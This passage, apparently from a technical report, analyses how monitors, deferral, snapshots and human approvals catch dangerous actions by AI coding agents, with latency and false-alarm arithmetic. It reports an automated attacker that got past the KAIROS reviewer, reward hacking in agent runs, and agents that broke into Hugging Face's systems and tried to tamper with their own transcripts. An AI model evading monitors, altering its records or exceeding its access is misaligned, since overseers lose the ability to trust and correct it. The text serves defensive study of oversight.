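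Deferral disrupted tasks more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks where the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. KAIROS cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%, mainly because later steps needed the real result of a held action. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual completion rate, and those with two or more kept 62%.

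Attackers can also target the reviewer, because it has to read untrusted text to make its decision. When an automated attacker rewrote its instructions over six rounds to get past KAIROS, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, which led the reviewer to treat the document's instructions as the user's own.

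KAIROS would probably help less with the branch deletion. Its policy depends on where values came from, and the branch names came from the project's own server. If the operator had listed that server as trusted, KAIROS could release the deletion without asking anyone. The operator could add a rule that forbids deleting remote branches, but that rule would also block deletions that users want.

### Snapshots and their limits

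Staging holds a change until somebody approves it. A snapshot saves the current state before the change goes ahead, so a user can restore it. Snapshots are useful when every check has wrongly approved an action.

Fokou's system takes a snapshot before it overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, and a user can restore the old version with a command. By default, it keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, so an agent that edits hundreds of files in one session could cause the system to delete a snapshot the user later needs. Fokou's tests measured how many attacks the system blocked, how often it blocked harmless actions and how long the checks took, but not how well users recovered from a mistake.

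Neither method works for every action. A harness can hold an email before sending it, but it can't give the agent a genuine reply in the meantime. A request for a web page can leak a password in the address, so the harness has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. Restoring the files on the sender's machine won't retrieve a message that has already gone out. Fokou acknowledges that emails, published messages and calls to outside services may be impossible to reverse, and recommends requiring human approval for such irreversible actions.

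A snapshot also has to include the data that the action would delete. A snapshot of the agent's project folder might not contain the work on the 14 remote branches, so the harness would have to copy those branches from the server before running the delete command.

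## How much time each monitor has and takes

If the harness doesn't hold a call, an alarm prevents the action only if it arrives soon enough. The time available runs from when a warning sign appears in the trajectory to the point of no return. Within that time, the monitor must reach a verdict and the stop signal must take effect.

### When a stop arrives in time

Let *A* be the time available, *M* the time until the monitor reaches its verdict and *S* the time the stop signal needs. The stop is in time if

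*M* + *S* < *A*

*M* starts when the warning sign appears, so it includes any time spent collecting text or waiting in a queue. *A* may be many hours for a payment that settles the next day, but less than a second for a deletion that the harness runs immediately.

Published lead times start at the alarm, so they already exclude *M*, but they still have to be longer than *S*. Some of ProbGuard's warnings in simulated driving came 0.01 seconds before the violation, which is too late for almost any stop signal to work.

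A blocking check meets the condition by making the action wait for the monitor's verdict. Suppose the check starts at the commit token, and let *R* be the time between the monitor's approval and the point of no return. The harness can't run the call before the verdict, so *A* = *M* + *R*. It never runs a rejected call, so it needs no stop signal and *S* is zero. The condition becomes *M* < *M* + *R*, which holds however slow the monitor is. However, blocking delays every checked call by *M*, and nearly all of those calls are harmless. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the harness fails open.

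The original inequality still applies when a check runs in parallel. KAIROS avoids some of the delay by holding an action's effects for review while the agent keeps working.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. It finishes a plan, then writes 400 tokens of reasoning and a 40-token command that ends with the commit token. The tenth token of the command is a flag that reveals the danger, such as `--delete`. The harness runs the command immediately, and the effect is instant and permanent.

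| Where the warning sign appears | Tokens left | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| End of the plan | 440 | 8.8 s |
| Start of the command | 40 | 0.8 s |
| The revealing flag | 30 | 0.6 s |
| Commit token | 0 | 0 s |

The monitors' speeds in the next table are also assumptions. The one-token classifier reads the transcript and answers yes or no. The reasoning reviewer takes 0.3 seconds to read the transcript, then writes 200 tokens at the same speed as the agent. A stop signal takes 0.05 seconds.

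| Monitor | Time to verdict | With stop signal | Latest moment it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.001 s | 0.051 s | 3 tokens before the command ends |
| One-token classifier | 0.3 s | 0.35 s | 18 tokens before the command ends |
| Reasoning reviewer | 4.3 s | 4.35 s | 178 tokens before the command begins |

The probe and the classifier can both react to the flag in time. Unless the harness holds the call, the reviewer, which is the most thorough of these monitors, has to start while the agent is still reasoning. It then has the weakest evidence, because there is no command to read yet.

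If the probe, the classifier or the reviewer starts at the commit token, it has no time to stop the command unless the harness waits for its verdict. Waiting for the probe adds almost nothing to the 8.8 seconds between the plan and the end of the command, while waiting for the classifier adds about 3% and waiting for the reviewer adds 49%.

Sending only suspicious calls to the reviewer removes most of that delay. The fast first stage of Claude Code's classifier passed about 8.5% of ordinary calls to its reasoning stage. At that rate, the average delay in this example would be 0.3 + 0.085 × 4.3, or about 0.67 seconds.

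An early alarm can also shorten the wait. If a probe fires 100 tokens before the command begins, the agent takes another 2.8 seconds to reach the commit token. A reviewer that starts at the alarm would hold the call for only 1.5 seconds after that. But it would start before the command was written, so it would still need to check the command before approving it.

Faster models leave monitors less time. At 200 tokens per second, the agent would write the command in 0.2 seconds, so a classifier that still needed 0.35 seconds would be too late even if it started at the first token. The reviewer would be less affected if it ran on equally fast hardware, because it spends most of its time writing. It would need 1.35 seconds, and the agent would take 2.2 seconds to get from the plan to the end of the command.

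### What monitors cost to run

A probe is useful as the first check mainly because it needs little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compared probes on Llama-3.3-70B with separate language models that read the same text. The probes ranked cases about as well as fine-tuned monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used around a millionth of the compute.

For each token, a simple probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B needs about a millionth as many arithmetic operations as a language model with 8 billion parameters. The language model performs about 16 billion operations for each token it reads. Llama-3.3-70B produces 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so the probe needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations.

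In the example above, the probe is 300 times faster than the one-token classifier, rather than a million times, because a language model can read many tokens at once on its own hardware. The saving also depends on the monitored model's activations being available already. A developer who has to pass the transcript through a second model to get activations, as TACIT does, has to count that model's computation too.

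When false positives were limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The researchers therefore suggest using the probe as a filter. They ranked all the cases by probe score, sent those nearest the middle to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those cases. For a given amount of compute, this did better than either monitor alone. A live monitor would have to fix the boundaries of that middle band in advance, since it can't rank a call against calls that haven't happened yet. It would also never send the language model a dangerous call that the probe had scored very low.

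More recent work strengthens the case for probes but does not update the million-fold figure. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes probes for reward hacking in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. The probes can run in real time, and they caught cases that language models reading the agent's reasoning missed. Goodfire calls using a second language model as the judge "slow and prohibitively expensive" at scale.

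But Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. A perfect filter would send all of those runs to the next monitor, so it would save little. Filtering is useful when the behaviour is rare, as irreversible actions seem to be.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the best figure for the compute a complete monitoring system uses. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the models it monitors, though the share varies widely between workloads. The system begins with probes, which use almost no compute, so the later reviewers presumably account for most of the 20%.

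Holding an action also takes time, even before anyone judges it. Hempel and colleagues measured about 1.9 milliseconds of extra delay per file operation in KAIROS and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. Both are far less than the 20 milliseconds the example agent takes to write one token. But a single command can touch many files, and installing a large software package might write 10,000 of them to the project folder, which would add 19 seconds if the operations ran one after another. These figures cover intercepting the operation and don't include any time a reviewer spends on a deferred action.

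### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents has moved from reviewing finished sessions towards stopping agents while they run. According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, the system OpenAI described in March 2026 used GPT-5.4 to rate the severity of each session within 30 minutes of its completion. The review therefore usually began too late to act on anything the agent did during the session.

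In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and to every use of the more capable Astra with tools.

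OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the system as four automated layers followed by a human response. The table combines these layers with the timings OpenAI gave in August.

| Layer | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Score the model's activations and pass possible problems on | At every token the model generates |
| 1: model-based reviewer; 2: investigative agent; 3: automated investigation | Examine tool actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of activity, using more compute as a case moves up | OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing the activity |
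| Human response | Safety, security and research staff investigate likely breaches of a critical security boundary | Staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes |

The 30 minutes were counted from the end of the session in March, but by August they were counted from when the monitoring system surfaces something. If an agent does something dangerous in the first hour of a ten-hour session, the March system might not rate it until nine and a half hours later. The August system could raise an alert while the agent is still working.

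Even so, 30 minutes is much longer than a single command usually takes. The agent in the worked example could write 90,000 tokens in that time, enough for about 200 rounds of reasoning and commands if its tools took no time to run. Alerts on this timescale can interrupt an intrusion that takes many steps, but come too late to stop a deletion. To prevent a single harmful action, OpenAI has to rely more on its other safeguards, such as sandboxes and network isolation, which limit what the action can affect.

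Stopping a model also takes time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of any model in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if Control Room goes down.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a monitor can either raise an alert or pause a job without waiting for staff, depending on the risk. To pause a job, the monitor sends its identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because that software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, which may be out of date. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

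*S* alone in the inequality can therefore be 35 seconds, about four times the 8.8 seconds available in the example, so even an instant alarm at the end of the plan could come too late. Control Room also works by refusing further output from the model, so it would not stop a command that the harness had already started.

### Automatic stops in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI brought a similar system to its customers with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the monitoring covers every use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost". *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised.

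In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. Through the API, the task stops, so a developer who has built an agent on Astra needs to plan for runs that end partway through. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

The announcement doesn't specify whether a tool call waits for the classifiers to finish. If it does, the check is blocking, and its speed affects only how long the user waits. If it doesn't, an irreversible call could take effect before the stop, and the user would be reviewing something that had already happened. It is safer for API customers to assume that the call doesn't wait. Their harness runs the tools they have defined, so they can add their own blocking check.

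### What a late review can still do

A review that finishes after an action has become irreversible can't prevent that action, however accurate the review is, but it can still prevent the next one. An agent that has leaked one file may be about to leak others, and an agent that misunderstood a clean-up request may repeat the mistake in the next repository.

Late review is also useful when the damage develops slowly or somebody can repair it. If an agent has exposed a password, the password's owner can change it before a thief uses it. A bank may be able to cancel a payment order before it settles, in which case a 30-minute review isn't late. After the branch deletion, a reviewer could still look for a colleague's copy of the work.

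Developers can also use what they find to prevent later incidents, for example by adding a rule that blocks a similar command before it runs. OpenAI says it monitors its models so widely partly to improve their alignment.

All of this depends on an accurate record of what the agent did. Goodfire notes that models involved in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A blocking check reads the call before it runs, but a review half an hour later may read a record the agent has had time to change. The harness therefore has to store the transcript somewhere the agent can't write to.

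## What false alarms cost

An agent may need only one retry to recover from a mistaken block. But a long task gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm, and if the alarms go to a person, that person may stop reading them.

### How false alarms build up over a task

Suppose a harmless task passes through *n* checks, each with a false positive rate of *p*, and the checks make their mistakes independently. Each check stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

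1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for a rate of 5% and for 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier.

| Checks in the task | 5% per check | 0.4% per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 33% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 55% |

Real checks are rarely independent. Without assuming independence, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that the chance of at least one false alarm during a task lies between *p* and *n* × *p* (or 100%, if that is lower). For ten checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. The low end applies if the same harmless tasks trigger every check, as might happen when a monitor reacts to the word "delete" in a task about deleting test files. A developer therefore can't calculate the rate per task from the rate per check, and has to measure it on whole tasks.

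Figures from deployed products combine correct blocks with mistaken ones. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes Auto-review, the classifier in the coding tool Cursor (OpenAI has a separate system also called Auto-review). It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. The second figure is lower than it would be if every block reached the user, because the agent often finds a safer route by itself. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial from Claude Code's classifier.

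How often a monitor runs can matter as much as how accurate it is. Suppose a task has 100 turns and one irreversible call. A monitor that checks the plan at every turn, with a false positive rate of 5%, will almost certainly raise at least one false alarm. A monitor with the same rate that checks only the irreversible call will raise one in 5% of tasks. To match that, the plan monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%. One irreversible call in 100 turns is realistic, since Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible.

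The gap is probably smaller in practice. An agent's plan often changes little from one turn to the next, so many false alarms will fall in the same tasks. The harness also can't always identify irreversible calls in advance, particularly when they go through a shell, so a monitor at the commit token has to check many harmless calls. But a monitor that reads plans has weaker evidence, which tends to raise its false positive rate at each check.

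### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the times it fires if dangerous calls are rare. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is dangerous. This rate is an assumption, but the other two figures come from Anthropic's tests of its classifier, which caught 83% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. Out of 100,000 calls:

- 100 are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 83 of them.
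- 99,900 are harmless, and the classifier blocks about 400 of them.

Only 83 of the 483 blocks, or about one in six, are correct. That share depends heavily on the assumed rate of dangerous calls, as the next table shows. The table also includes the classifier's fast first stage, which catches more of the dangerous calls (93.4%) but flags 8.5% of the harmless ones.

| Dangerous calls | Correct blocks, both stages | Correct flags, first stage alone |
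|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.1% |

Test sets can hide this problem because unsafe actions are usually far more common in them than in real work. In the AgentDojo test of TS-Guard, the guard model trained on individual tool calls, 29% of the calls were unsafe. TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls and wrongly flagged 7% of the safe ones, so about 84% of its alarms were correct. If one call in 1,000 were unsafe and both rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 80 would be correct.

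Whether one correct block in six is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. Anthropic says a false positive rate of 0.4% "sounds small" but would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session. Claude Code instead lets the agent try again. If a person had to review every block, they would see about five false alarms for each real one.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless alarm

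Developers can limit false alarms by raising a monitor's threshold, but the monitor may then catch very few attacks. Gao tested this on AgentDojo with a Qwen2.5-7B agent, running each attacked case ten times because a model's output varies. Right after the agent read the planted instruction, several monitors predicted whether it would carry out the attack. Every run contained an attack, so a monitor could not succeed just by detecting that the agent had been exposed to one.

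One probe averaged the activations over the agent's whole context and had an AUROC of 0.92. Gao set its threshold on separate calibration data, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attack at least once. With a 10% limit, it caught four.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every dangerous case, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and a monitor in use has only one. Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless cases and some dangerous ones. Eight of the harmless cases score higher than every dangerous case, and the other 92 score lower than all of them. A random dangerous case then outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But if the developer can accept at most five false alarms, the threshold has to be higher than the score of every dangerous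 case, and the monitor catches none of them. If the developer could accept eight, the monitor would catch them all.

Other monitors in the experiment raised too many false alarms. Gao set their thresholds to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%, but on the test cases a probe at the last token reached 18.7%. A text monitor and a monitor that combined the two both reached 20.0%. The 100 harmless calibration cases should have been enough for this limit. Gao calculates that a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. Both sets came from AgentDojo but used different user tasks, and that difference alone may have made the thresholds unreliable.

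### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A developer also needs enough harmless cases to certify a strict limit on false alarms. The highest threshold the data can justify is the highest score among the harmless calibration cases. That threshold is too low for a 5% limit only if every one of those cases came from the lower 95% of harmless scores. With *m* independent cases, the chance of this is 0.95 to the power *m*, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. Certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 harmless cases. A 10% limit takes 29, and a 0.4% limit would take 748.

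These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch anything. The cases also have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. In a second experiment, on web-browser tasks, Gao's calibration data included only 23 independent harmless task templates. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but Gao could not certify a threshold for even a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm.

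The zero out of 38 should be interpreted with some caution. The probe with the 0.92 AUROC was part of a secondary analysis, and its AUROC measures how well it ranked single attempts, while the detection figure counts cases of ten attempts each. The 38 cases were also two short of the 40 Gao had planned. The experiment covered one attack and one small model, and few deployed agents attempt the same task ten times. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the text monitor caught five of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% limit, and the combined monitor caught two. Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing the alarms.

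Strict limits do not always reduce detection this much. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests that did not involve an agent, a combined monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 caught 64% of cases at a 5% false positive limit. Gao trained a refusal-predicting probe specifically to perform well at low false positive rates. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall at the 10% limit from 78% to 81%, while recall at the 5% limit fell. A developer choosing between monitors should therefore compare their recall at the false positive rate planned for deployment.

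### Dividing an error budget among repeated checks

When a task has several checks, a developer can set one limit on false alarms for the whole task and divide it among them. Ruan and colleagues did this with probes that stop agents likely to fail. They placed a check after each of the first six rounds and set an overall target, such as letting at least 90% of eventually successful runs pass all six. The other 10% is the error budget, the share of those runs that the checks may stop by mistake.

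The simplest method is to make every check equally strict, but this worked badly. With a 90% target, it saved at most 8% of the tokens the agents would otherwise have generated, and in half of the combinations of model and task it saved nothing. Some probes had little to go on in the first round or two, so strictness there used up the budget without stopping many bad runs. Ruan and colleagues instead searched for the best division:

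1. They gave each check its own minimum pass rate for successful runs, choosing from six values between 85% and 100%. A value of 100% switches the check off. Six values for six checks make 46,656 combinations.
2. For each combination, they set the six thresholds using one group of tasks.
3. They simulated all six checks together on a second group of tasks, and discarded any combination that did not beat the overall target by two percentage points.
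4. From the rest, they chose the combination that saved the most tokens, and tested it on a third group of tasks.

With the 90% target, the chosen combinations saved between 25% and 60% of tokens, compared with 3% to 40% for the best single check. They saved more than the best single check in all 24 configurations of model, environment and target. The largest relative gain was for a Llama model on shopping tasks, where the probe became informative only after the second round. Dividing the budget raised savings in that setting from 2.8% of tokens with a single check to 24.7%.

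Simulating the checks together accounts for successful runs that several checks would mistakenly stop. Adding up the checks' separate error rates counts those runs more than once, so keeping the total below 10% would usually be stricter than necessary. The search can also settle on a combination that suits the second group of tasks only by chance. In one analysis of 20 random splits of the data, up to four missed the target despite the two-point margin. To guarantee a target, the developer has to test the final combination on fresh data. Certifying that 98% of successful runs survive takes at least 149 successful runs, and certifying 99% takes at least 299, by the same arithmetic as Gao's 59.

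To use the method for dangerous actions instead of failing runs, a developer would limit the share of harmless runs that the checks stop, then choose the combination of checks that catches the most dangerous runs. Comparing combinations requires enough recorded dangerous runs, which are rare. Trying every combination also becomes impossible when a task has 100 turns instead of six.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets one threshold for the whole run instead of dividing the allowed false-alarm rate among the checks. It records each successful calibration run's highest alarm score, then sets the threshold so that few of these maximums exceed it. A run triggers an alarm only if its highest score crosses the threshold, so the false-alarm limit covers all the checks, however many there are.

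Sadhuka and colleagues' score measures how much more likely the evidence so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. If the score were exact, a developer could guarantee a 5% limit on false alarms by raising the alarm when the evidence became 20 times as likely in a failing run. But they have to estimate the score, so they set the threshold from data. The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. If an agent moved on to much longer tasks, its score would have more chances to cross the threshold, and the developer would have to set the threshold again.

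### What happens when people answer the alarms

A harness can send its alarms to a person instead of blocking the call, but people have limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical monitors for the same coding agent, one that sends the reviewer five approval requests and one that sends 300. By the 300th routine request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and may let a malicious action through. The monitor that sends more requests can therefore give less protection.

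Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Even a careful reviewer might approve nearly all of them, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

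The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. The testers would have added little as a second check, because they stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

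Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer would. Those who had answered more than 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click, which could explain part of the decline. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have blocked.

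People did much better in two other studies where dangerous requests were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure.

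| Study | How common the bad requests were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% of commands | About 66% |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of how common the bad requests were. Wauters's players knew they were looking for threats, while Yan counted actions outside the assigned task as "overreach", including some fairly harmless ones, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But people would probably be less alert in real work, where threats are rarer than in either study. Even in Yan's short session, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, although this was not part of the task.

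Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would help. For another group, a model automatically approved eight of the 18 actions and sent participants the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group stopped 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, so the result doesn't contradict the decline in Anthropic's study. But it suggests that removing prompts won't help people recognise problems they would otherwise miss.

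Reviewers can also become less thorough over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

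Frequent prompts also lead some users to switch the checks off. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an approval rule broad enough to let the agent run practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, so a harness shouldn't treat them as a sign that the user wants the same action approved automatically.

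Approving fewer prompts by hand doesn't always mean paying less attention. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work.

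### What plan rejections show about danger

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people read plans and are willing to disagree with them. Reviewing a plan also lets the user make one decision about many steps before the agent starts the work.

The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people catch more danger in them, because a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem, changes too many files or uses a library the user dislikes. Anthropic's data on interruptions, a different kind of pushback, also suggest that users object for reasons other than danger. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists was that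 an action looked dangerous. The two rejection rates also cover different material, since a routine command gives a user far less to object to than a plan for a whole feature.

A fair comparison would plant a dangerous step in some plans, as Anthropic's study planted a dangerous command among the prompts, and count how many people noticed it. The result would depend partly on how detailed the plans were. A user who read "delete 14 branches from the shared server" could easily object, but one who read "remove stale branches" might approve it, thinking it meant local branches.

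## When an interruption helps, and which checkpoint to choose

An accurate monitor can still make an agent worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts at each step whether an agent's task will fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system interrupted the agent, up to three times per task. It either undid the latest action and let the agent retry, or left the action in place and added a warning.

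The researchers tried both responses with the critic's raw scores and with its recalibrated scores. The table shows how the best of these four variants changed the share of tasks completed, in percentage points.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA (answering questions) | GAIA (research tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | −2.3 | −4.4 | +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | −3.3 | +1.1 |
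| MiniMax-M2.1 | −25.5 | −30.0 | +0.5 |

MiniMax often got stuck when it was interrupted. On HotPotQA, it gave no answer in 46.1% of tasks with interruptions, compared with 3.3% without them, because one interruption tended to trigger another until the agent ran out of steps. Better timing would not have solved the problem. Qwen completed 51% of tasks when the critic chose when to interrupt, 49% when it was interrupted equally often but at random moments, and 57% when it was not interrupted.

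### The break-even failure rate

Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without interruptions. Interruptions rescue a share *r* of those tasks, and spoil a share *d* of the tasks that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is

*p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

This is positive when *p* · *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *d*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* · (*r* + *d*) > *d*, so interruptions help only if

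*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, interruptions rescued about 12% of Qwen's failing tasks (*r*) and spoiled about 56% of its successful ones (*d*). The threshold failure rate is therefore 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%. Qwen failed 89% of the time, so interruptions should help, and the formula gives a gain of 4.5 points. The pilot's actual gain was 4.7 points, but *r* and *d* came from the same tasks, so this agreement doesn't test the formula. On the full set of 202 tasks, which is a better test, the best gain was 2.8 points, so the pilot predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the size.

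The same arithmetic shows how much interruptions harmed MiniMax's performance. It completed 64% of HotPotQA tasks without interruptions and 25.5 points fewer with them, so the interruptions must have spoiled at least 40% of its successes. To offset that loss, they would have had to rescue about 71% of its failures.

Interruptions spoiled only HotPotQA tasks that the agent would have solved within its first two steps, so Vasudev and colleagues advise against interrupting that early. This advice may not apply to longer tasks. On ALFWorld, undoing actions at any point raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 7.9%, while undoing them only late in the run lowered it to 4.3%. These differences are too small to be reliable, but they don't support waiting.

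### Why task success is the wrong measure

The break-even formula weights a rescued task and a spoiled task equally. That makes sense for trivia questions, where either mistake means one wrong answer. It makes much less sense when one failure destroys the only copy of somebody's work and the other just means asking the agent again. The formula also leaves out harm done during a completed task, such as deleting the wrong branches.

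Suppose instead that each failure causes a loss of *H* and each spoiled task a loss of *C*. Interruptions are then worthwhile when *p* · *r* · *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *d* · *C*. With the pilot's values for *r* and *d*, the break-even failure rate falls from 82% to about 4.5% if *H* is 100 times *C*.

In the opposite case, stopping a failure saves very little. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms whose failed attempts all ended at a time limit. Stopping a doomed attempt saved only the remaining time, while a false alarm required a reset and a fresh attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could stop only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts before its false alarms outweighed the savings. A monitor that prevents irreversible harm can raise far more false alarms and still be worthwhile, because each correct stop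 saves *H*.

### A cost rule for irreversible harm

When an alarm sounds, let *q* be the probability that the agent is about to cause irreversible harm, and *v* the chance that a stop would prevent it. *H* is the loss from the harm, and *C* is the cost of a false stop, including the chance that it derails the task. Stopping saves *q* · *v* · *H* on average and costs (1 − *q*) · *C*, so the harness should stop the agent when

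*q* · *v* · *H* > (1 − *q*) · *C*

Solving for *q* gives the threshold:

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *v* · *H*)

If losing the branches would cost $500 and a false stop costs $20, a stop that always works is justified when the probability of losing them without it is above 3.8%. If the stop works only half the time, the threshold rises to 7.4%. If the loss is $5,000 and the stop always works, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

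Some costs arise whether or not the alarm is right, such as the delay while somebody investigates. If this costs *D*, the threshold becomes

*q* > (*C* + *D*) / (*C* + *v* · *H*)

With *D* at $10, the threshold in the $500 example rises from 3.8% to 5.8%. If *D* is greater than *v* · *H*, no probability is high enough to justify stopping.

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar cost model to alarms in ordinary business processes, namely loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits. The model also accounts for interventions becoming less effective over time. For example, a benefits agency that investigates an overpayment late has already paid out money it may never recover.

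The *q* in the rule is a real probability, which a developer has to estimate from the monitor's recall and false positive rate and from how common harm is in the agent's actual work. The monitor's score usually can't be used as *q*, because a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such cases end in harm.

Average loss may also be too lenient a test when a single loss would be catastrophic. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that allows an action only if its expected loss is no greater than the loss from not acting, and the probability of a large loss is within a separate limit. That limit can block an action that has an acceptable average loss but a small chance of ruin.

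Developers also shouldn't leave the agent's model to guess these costs. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely in how sure they need to be before acting without asking a person. Two sizes of Qwen3.5 had thresholds 25 percentage points apart. Telling a model the costs and letting it reason at length brought its choices close to the best available.

### The branch deletion at three checkpoints

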